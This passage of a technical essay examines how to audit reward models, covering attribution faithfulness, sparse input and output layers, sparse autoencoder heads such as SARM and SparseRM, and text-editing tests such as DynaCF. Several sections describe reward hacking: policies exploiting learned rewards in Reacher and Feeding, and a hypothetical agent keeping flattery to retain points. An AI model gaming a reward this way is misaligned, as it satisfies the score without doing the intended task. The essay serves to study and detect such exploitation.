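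The theorem doesn't apply directly to connection counts or neuron strength, which are neither complete nor linear. But positive values of neuron strength have the same weakness, because rescaling and cancellation allow an input with any positive strength to have any effect. An input with a strength of zero has no connections, so it can't affect the output, whereas a SHAP attribution of zero is compatible with any behaviour near the example.

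The theorem's criterion does not count this in the wiring's favor. A rule that flags every input with a path to the score catches all real dependencies, so its sensitivity is 1, but it also flags inputs whose paths cancel, so its worst-case specificity is 0. A rule that flags every input gets the same result. The criterion measures whether a rule works for every possible model, whereas an auditor examining one model can be certain that the score does not depend on an input whose column is empty.

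Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of an input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random evaluations raise no false alarms and have a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 evaluations to give over 90%.

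The auditor needs $L$, and in a ReLU network can compute it from the connections by summing the absolute products of the weights along all paths from the input. If the sum is 5 instead of 1, reaching 90% takes 28 evaluations instead of 5. If there is no path, the sum is zero and no evaluations are necessary. A sparse network with small path sums therefore needs fewer evaluations, even if the sums predict the test results poorly.

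Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) partly defend SHAP in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They agree that an input can have a SHAP value of zero at every recorded example and still affect the output. However, they prove that if the user first shuffles every column of the data independently, a small average SHAP value over the shuffled data means that discarding the input changes the predictions little. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who ask about behaviour near a single example. An auditor could use this result to dismiss an input that still has connections, which the mask alone can't justify, but only within the range of recorded values.

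### The same scores from different connections

Jacovi and Goldberg sort tests of faithfulness by their underlying assumptions, which they don't necessarily endorse. One assumption is that two models that always give the same output reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain them identically. Rankings based on connections easily break this rule, because rescaling the layers changes neuron strength but not the function. Splitting a hidden unit into two half-strength copies doubles that unit's connections and leaves the score unchanged. Even empty columns can differ between two such models, if one has no path from an input and the other has paths that cancel. This difference is harmless as long as the auditor treats a path only as a reason to suspect that the model depends on the input.

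Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. A mask satisfies this because it is the same for every input, but for the same reason it can't show that temperature matters at 36 degrees but not at 20. Heat maps also rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This fails when a hidden unit responds only to a combination, such as many toys in a warm room.

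Jacovi and Goldberg also object to refuting explanations by counterexample, because they expect every explanation to fail somewhere. Their objection is a fair defence of connection counts, since the examples above don't show how often trained reward models resemble them. An auditor needs to measure how often the ranking is right.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a suitable test that requires neither retraining nor human judgement. It uses pairs of equally accurate models for which an attribution method ranks different inputs highest. Each model should be more sensitive to its own top input than to the other model's. A tester could find the most connected input in each of R2N's three reward networks, perturb those inputs, and count how often both networks in a pair behave as predicted. If connections were uninformative and the networks' sensitivities unrelated,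 this would happen about 25% of the time. A rate near 25% would therefore be strong evidence against the ranking.

Disagreement between the networks would not in itself be a failure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked by the program Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (here, covering every input) all at once. Suppose one good model relies on the angle of a joint and another on the angle of the neighbouring joint. A faithful ranking must order the two angles differently for each model, but a stable ranking must keep the same order. Averaging the three R2N masks would give a more stable list, but it might not describe any of the three networks.

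### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Different measures can also give opposite verdicts on the same explanations. Suppose a text reward model gives an answer two points if it flatters the user at the beginning, at the end or both, and one point if it cites a source. An answer that does all three scores 3. Two candidate explanations name the opening flattery and the citation:

| Explanation | Loss of score if it is removed | Loss of score if only it remains |
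|---|---|---|
| Opening flattery | 0 | 1 |
| Citation | 1 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the citation higher because removing it causes a larger loss, while sufficiency ranks the flattery higher because keeping only the flattery causes a smaller loss. The rankings differ because the two metrics test different claims, and both measurements are correct.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the conflict between measures to differences in what they test. The paper expresses eight published measures in a common form, consisting of a set of altered inputs, a rule for judging the change in the output, and a way of combining the results. Some measures check whether attributions predict the size of a change, some whether removing the named inputs lowers the output, and some whether the named inputs are enough.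 The choice among them has to depend on the explanation's intended use, because the explanation itself doesn't determine it. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the rules for those notices narrow the choice of measure.

Nobody has written such rules for reward models, but the purpose of an audit gives some guidance. Removing the opening flattery has no effect because the closing flattery replaces it, so an auditor who relied on comprehensiveness alone would miss the larger reward. An agent could drop everything except one flattering sentence and keep two of its three points. Sufficiency is therefore the better measure here for finding ways to exploit the score.

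*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead recommends using several faithfulness measures and reporting where they disagree, citing evidence that popular ones correlate weakly. This is a sensible precaution, but measures needn't agree if they test different claims, so the auditor should first decide what the connections are supposed to show. If the claim is that inputs outside a list don't matter, the natural test is to vary those inputs and check that the score stays the same. A list of every input with a path to the score will always pass this test. If the claim is that inputs near the top of the list matter most, the auditor has to vary the listed inputs and compare the effects.

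The choice of measure also affects whether sparsity seems to make attributions more faithful. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied a pruned image model by restoring pixels to a blank image in the order an attribution method ranked them and recording the model's confidence in its original answer. The dense model's attributions beat a random order by 0.20, and fine-tuning the model without removing weights raised the advantage to 0.32. When the researchers pruned the model and trained it to imitate a dense one, the advantage rose by only 0.05 at 70% sparsity and 0.03 at 90%. But when they divided the confidence during restoration by the model's confidence on the complete image, the pruned models did worse than the dense one.

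## Direct examinations of reward models

Most of the tests so far come from research on classifiers and language models. A few researchers have examined reward models directly, and some found serious faults in models with high accuracy. These models were dense, so they had no mask to read, but the reports are detailed enough to work out what a sparse input layer would have revealed.

### A reward for the missing goal

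Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model for a simple game in which an agent walks to a goal block. The goal appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner of an 11 × 11 grid, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. The model's input is two greyscale images, one from before each move and one from after it. They trained it on the game's true rewards instead of on preferences, which should have made the reward easier to learn.

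The true rule needs both images. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the game's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent is on that spot in the second. Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to every pixel and found that the model was sensitive mainly to the second image. They guessed that it followed a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible in the second image and 1 if not. To test the guess, they built images by hand:

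| Images | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | a negative number |

Suppose the model had been a fully connected network with a sparse input layer, and training had cut off every pixel of the first image. The no-path guarantee would have proved that the model can't follow the true rule, because the second image looks the same whether the agent is covering the goal or there is no goal. But the gradients for the first image were small rather than zero, so training might have kept a few of its pixels, and the mask would then have proved nothing. The mask also wouldn't have shown what the model does with the second image. The correct rule and the learned one both depend on the corners, so connections from the corner pixels would have looked sensible.

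Despite the wrong rule, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one in a version of the game with two goals, because the model still gave a higher score on a goal (about 0) than off it (slightly below 0). But if the game included an object that deletes all the goals, the agent would head for that object. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag many dependencies that never affect behaviour. An auditor who follows up every surviving connection in a sparse model would also investigate many such dependencies.

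They also trained reward models on the screens of two Atari games. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it depended most consistently on the score counter, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. (Breakout's counter changes one step too late to be useful.) These models were convolutional, so no mask could have shown this dependence by keeping only the connections from the counter. The researchers instead erased the counter, and the Seaquest reward became much noisier.

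### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) covers named variables in the most detail. Its reward models learn from comparisons, and the paper lists which inputs affect the true reward (causal features) and which don't (distractors). The tasks include Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target; Feeding, where a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, where a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

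Tien and colleagues took an expert policy for each task, replaced varying shares of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 pairs, which they labelled using the true reward. They trained a small network on these labels and then trained a policy on the network's scores. The results are averages of three runs:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
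|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak reinforcement learning can't explain the failures, because the policies were successfully optimizing the learned rewards. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy (277 against 124 in Feeding).

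In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. Eight of the 13 inputs are distractors, including the angular velocities of the two joints. States with a high reward had slightly higher velocities in the training data, so the model learned a small positive slope for velocity. This slope hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but a spinning arm moves far faster than anything in the data. With a slope of 0.05, for example, a speed of 2 adds 0.1 points and a speed of 100 adds 5.

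If the mask had included connections from the velocities, the auditor would have listed them as suspect inputs, and anyone who knew the task would have asked why the reward model used them. A ranking by neuron strength might have put the velocities near the bottom, since the slope was small. The danger came from how far the agent could push the input, which the weights don't show.

Tien and colleagues also deleted the distractors from the input, which is in effect a test of a perfect mask. In Reacher, this greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. In Feeding, it didn't help, because the model had learned the wrong function of an input it was supposed to use. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, roughly $-|d|$,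 but the model learned something closer to $d$. The two agree in front of the face, where most of the training runs took place. At 0.2 behind the mouth, the true term is −0.2 and the learned one is +0.2, so the robot carried the spoon past the patient's head.

No input mask could have revealed this, because the column for $d$ should have connections and would have had them. To find the problem, the auditor would have needed to move the spoon behind the head and notice that the score kept rising.

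The reward model failed on Itch Scratching even with no distractors, perfect labels, more data and every relevant measurement available. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The model didn't learn to combine these conditions, and performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. A mask can show that the relevant inputs are present, but not that the model combines them properly.

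Another Feeding experiment hid the food's location. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The main Feeding model had this information and still succeeded only 60.3% of the time, so results vary a good deal between set-ups. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed this information. Without it, the reward model relied more on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's action. A missing input has no column of weights to inspect, so an auditor would notice its absence only by comparing the inputs with a list of what ought to matter.

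Test accuracy did not reveal any of these problems. When a simulated person mislabelled just under 3% of the comparisons, test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards for Feeding using EPIC, which ignores certain differences between reward functions that can't change the best policy. On the states in the training data, the model trained with mistaken labels was closer to the true reward than the model trained with perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). An erasure test confined to recorded comparisons could therefore make the worse model look better.

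Tien and colleagues' results for a simulated half-cheetah are relevant to R2N, the method that makes a reward model's input layer sparse, because much of the evidence for R2N comes from a similar cheetah. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned cheetah reward was roughly in line with the true one, which they attributed to the true reward depending on essentially one input, the forward speed. Reacher would be a harder test because its distractors are real measurements that correlate with success and that the robot controls. If R2N's mask dropped Reacher's joint velocities, that would be far better evidence than dropping random numbers. The benchmark's code and data are public.

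### Text has no column for flattery

In a language reward model, properties such as flattery and length are spread across many tokens, so no particular input connections correspond to them. Masking some of the dimensions that represent each token wouldn't help, because every word uses the same dimensions (4,096 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters). Checking whether a particular word has a path to the score wouldn't show whether the model depends on flattery or correctness, because an answer can flatter without using that word, and its correctness depends partly on facts that aren't in the text.

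In place of input connections, researchers have tried the model's layers, features learned from its internal states, and edits to the text itself.

### Splitting the score across layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts tools for studying language models to reward models. They start from the fact that a reward model ends in a linear step. Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total. The score therefore splits into one part per layer:

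$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(w_r^\top \text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^\top \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\right) + b_r.$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's starting representation and $w_r$ contains the weights of the scalar head. The 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers make 64 components. The split is exact for a given answer if we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed.

Nadaf applied this to two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs. This does not necessarily mean that the models determine the reward at the very end.

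Activation patching gives a different picture. It runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's activations with those from the rejected answer, and measures the change in the score. Nadaf ranked the 64 components by each method and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
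| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but patching the last few MLP layers had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer changed the score by 30.3 points.

The first layer's large effect is expected, since every later layer builds on it. Suppose an early component writes a signal that the head doesn't use, and a later component reads that signal and adds 20 points to the score. The early component's direct contribution is 0, but removing it lowers the score by 20 points. Neuron strength doesn't capture this indirect effect, because it leaves out the later layers.

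Nadaf attributes the small effect of the late layers to redundancy, with parallel routes compensating if one fails. This can't explain the small effect of the last MLP layer, because only the normalisation and the linear head come after it. Replacing its output should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. The effect could still be near zero if 5.6 is the layer's contribution to one answer and its contribution to the other is similar. Alternatively, the two answers may have different lengths, so that the swap put activations at the wrong positions. In either case, the negative correlations would be weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

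The evidence is also thin. The comparison used six pairs, one for each entry in the table, and patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair. Six pairs are enough to show that an exact split of the score can be a poor guide to what happens when a component is changed, but not to estimate how often. An auditor also couldn't learn from a ranking of layers, even a perfect one, whether the model rewards flattery.

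The library also looks for directions in the internal state that represent concepts. Of the six that Nadaf extracted from Skywork, "agreement" was the most closely aligned with the head's weights, with a cosine of 0.34, and adding one unit of it raised the score by 1.0. This increase mostly repeats what the cosine already showed, so it adds little causal confirmation. For all six concepts, the rise was between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine, a pattern that follows from simple arithmetic when a vector is added just before a linear head.

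When tested on actual text, Skywork scored sycophantic answers far lower than the alternatives, though two pairs are weak evidence. Still, a direction labelled "agreement" raises the score even though the model apparently penalizes sycophancy. This is a good reason not to treat a direction's label as a property of the text.

### Sparse heads over learned features

The closest substitute for a readable input layer is a readable output layer. The developer treats the model's internal features as the inputs and makes the final linear step sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this for classifiers. They kept the rest of the network as it was and fitted a new final layer with the elastic net, which for an ordinary regression minimises

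$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right).$$

$X$ contains the features, $\beta$ contains their weights, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the lasso. Using just 20 to 30 of an ImageNet classifier's 2,048 features for each class reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

They then checked whether the features with the largest weights account for the predictions. For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy in per cent was:

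| Final layer | All features | Top five only | All except the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. An auditor who read the dense layer's five largest weights would have learned almost nothing about what the model depends on, since it does just as well without those features. With the sparse layer, the model's performance depends entirely on the top five features. This is partly by construction, because a layer with few nonzero weights has little else to use, but an auditor wants a complete list of the features the model uses.

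People also understood the sparse layers better. Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of five features and asked which of three images the model would score highest for an unnamed class. The annotators were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The most useful example for reward models is a toxicity classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating words for identity groups as signs of abuse. With a sparse final layer, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for the features that count against toxicity, which suggested that the retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the classifier stopped calling them toxic. The published examples started barely above the threshold of 0.5 and fell by only 0.03 to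 0.06, so the changes in label reflect small changes in score. Still, the researchers were right to use the sparse layer to find a possible dependence and then confirm it by editing the text.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a language reward model along these lines, called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on internal states from the middle of a Llama model, discarded all the later layers, and put a linear head on the autoencoder's features. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the internal state at the last token, the score is

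$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

In the version of SARM based on an 8-billion-parameter model, TopK keeps the 192 largest of 65,536 feature activations and sets the rest to zero. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with more parameters. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help.

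The formula is useful to an auditor because changing $w_i$ can't affect the score of any answer on which feature $i$ is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to risky questions rose and other scores barely changed.

But SARM's activations are sparse, and its weights are not. Nothing pushes the head's weights to zero, so any of the 65,536 features can affect the score of some answer, and there is no short list of what the model depends on. The layers below the autoencoder are also dense. The head's weights show how features affect the score, but not how the text affects the features.

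The labels also need checking. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activate each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but its published examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", a stock closing line with no ethical content. If the feature responds to polite endings, an audit that relies on the label could miss the kind of shortcut it should find.

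*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is less readable, despite its name. It uses autoencoder features that are active much more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse, taking the top 128 of each. It computes the inner product $\langle \mathbf{z}, \mathbf{d}_j\rangle$ between the model's internal state $\mathbf{z}$ and each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. A small network with 512 hidden units then turns the 256 results into a score.

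This does give a guarantee of the no-path kind, since any change in the internal state at right angles to all 256 directions leaves the score alone. But an inner product is usually nonzero even when the feature itself is inactive, and the small network can mix all 256 numbers freely. The paper's own controls also suggest that the choice of directions matters little for accuracy (in per cent):

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
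|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within three points of the selected ones in accuracy, presumably because a couple of hundred projections of almost any kind preserve most of the information the head uses. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the selected features are the ones that people's preferences depend on. Liu, Li and colleagues found that language models trained with SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with the whole-state version, and they attribute the gain to SparseRM's more robust features. The differences are small enough that I would want repeated runs before relying on them.

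Sparse preference weights also have a statistical advantage. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) considers a model with $d$ parameters, of which only $k$ are nonzero. With $n$ comparisons, the lower bound on the estimation error is of order $(k/n)\log(d/k)$, compared with $d/n$ without sparsity. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 20$, the sparse bound is about 38 times smaller, ignoring constants. Estimators that exploit sparsity also beat common baselines on language-model preference data. This suggests that a sparse head could learn from fewer comparisons, but the result concerns sparsity in the preference parameters and doesn't cover sparsity in the language model's own weights. A proper test of the latter would be to train a reward model on top of a weight-sparse language model and compare it with a dense one of equal accuracy.

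### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse head is only as informative as the features it reads, and those depend partly on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights can break the same internal state into different features. Suppose one autoencoder's dictionary contains features $a$ and $b$, and the score is $2a$. Another autoencoder might instead learn $f_1 = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (a-b)/\sqrt2$, which makes the same score $\sqrt2 f_1 + \sqrt2 f_2$. An auditor could therefore correctly report that the score depends on one feature or on two equally important ones, depending on which autoencoder they used.

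Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at around 8%.

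Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features are individually hard to reproduce, but they lie in a region of the internal state that every run finds, much like $f_1$ and $f_2$ above. This is fairly reassuring for a reward model with a sparse head, but I worry that the unstable features often respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Reward models are known to overvalue formatting, so an auditor can't dismiss these features as unimportant.

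Feature stability also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders per setting on a small language model. They found that 64% of all features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. They also cite Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The Llama result is more worrying for SARM than the 3% figure, which doesn't carry over because SARM's 192 active features are a much smaller fraction of its model's width than 256 was of the small model's.

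The amount of training data also matters, and reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, doesn't show when there is too little. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million internal states. After 5 million states, reconstruction was often close to the reference's, but for one Gemma model only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference, rising to 29% after 50 million. SARM's autoencoder was trained on 50 million text sequences. If each sequence supplied one internal state, its training set was about as large as the one that gave a 29% match.

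Heap and colleagues found that plausible descriptions can fit the features of a random model about as well as those of a trained one, so they don't help separate good features from bad. Stability across autoencoder seeds is more informative, because the share of stable features collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. A developer of a model like SARM should therefore train it with several autoencoder seeds and check whether features with the same description get weights of the same sign and similar size.

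If that is impractical, Lim and colleagues offer a screen that needs only one autoencoder. Their classifier uses six statistics and ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often a feature is active. The best single statistic was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Stability alone doesn't make a description right, because a feature for polite endings could appear in every run and still be described as something else.

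### Editing one property of an answer

The other option is to edit the text instead of the model's internals. If an auditor removes the bold headings from an answer but keeps the content, a large change in the score shows that the model depends on formatting. This directly measures functional dependence on features that people care about. It works for any reward model, sparse or dense, and needs no autoencoder.

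Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, build such tests into training. For each pair of answers, rules produce versions of the preferred answer with less formatting, verbosity, emotive tone or stock phrasing, and simple checks discard versions that stray too far from the original. In answers about mathematics or code, for example, the numbers must survive. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $m_k$ be the same difference with the $k$-th edited version. The pair's sensitivity is

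$$s = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0],$$

where the second term adds a penalty of size $\mu$ for edits that leave the preferred answer behind. During training, the pair's loss gets a weight of $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$. If the only edit reduces a lead of 2 points to 1.5, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half. The method recomputes these weights as the model changes.

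DynaCF helped most where superficial cues are unreliable. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had scored below chance, as one would expect if it was following cues that favored the wrong answer, and DynaCF only raised it to chance.

When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Updating the sensitivities frequently raised it to 73.1%. Audit results also go out of date, because edits that had no effect on an earlier version of a reward model are poor evidence about the version that developers have since retrained.

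The sensitivity score can be misleading as an audit tool. If no edit passes the checks, the score is 0, so an untested pair gets the same score as one that passed every test. The penalty also applies when the reward model scored the wrong answer higher before any edit, which may have nothing to do with style. The method edits only preferred answers, although formatting may affect the rewards of rejected answers too.

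A more basic difficulty is that the properties of a text are hard to change one at a time. Michaud and colleagues could add a goal block and leave every other pixel alone, but nobody can halve the length of an answer and change nothing else. If the shorter answer scores lower, the model may be rewarding length, or it may be responding to the loss of something useful. Editing in both directions helps. Padding an answer with a sentence that adds nothing should not raise its score, and if it does, lost content can't be the explanation. The probes that come with Nadaf's library use one to three pairs per property, which is enough to suggest a bias but too few to measure it.

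Edits also test only the properties that somebody thought of, and a sparse head could suggest more. An auditor could take the features with the largest weights, write edits that add or remove what each label describes, and check that the score moves in the direction the weight implies. Edits to features with zero weight would serve as controls. For SARM's "ethical considerations" feature, I would start by adding "feel free to ask" to the end of an answer about long division.
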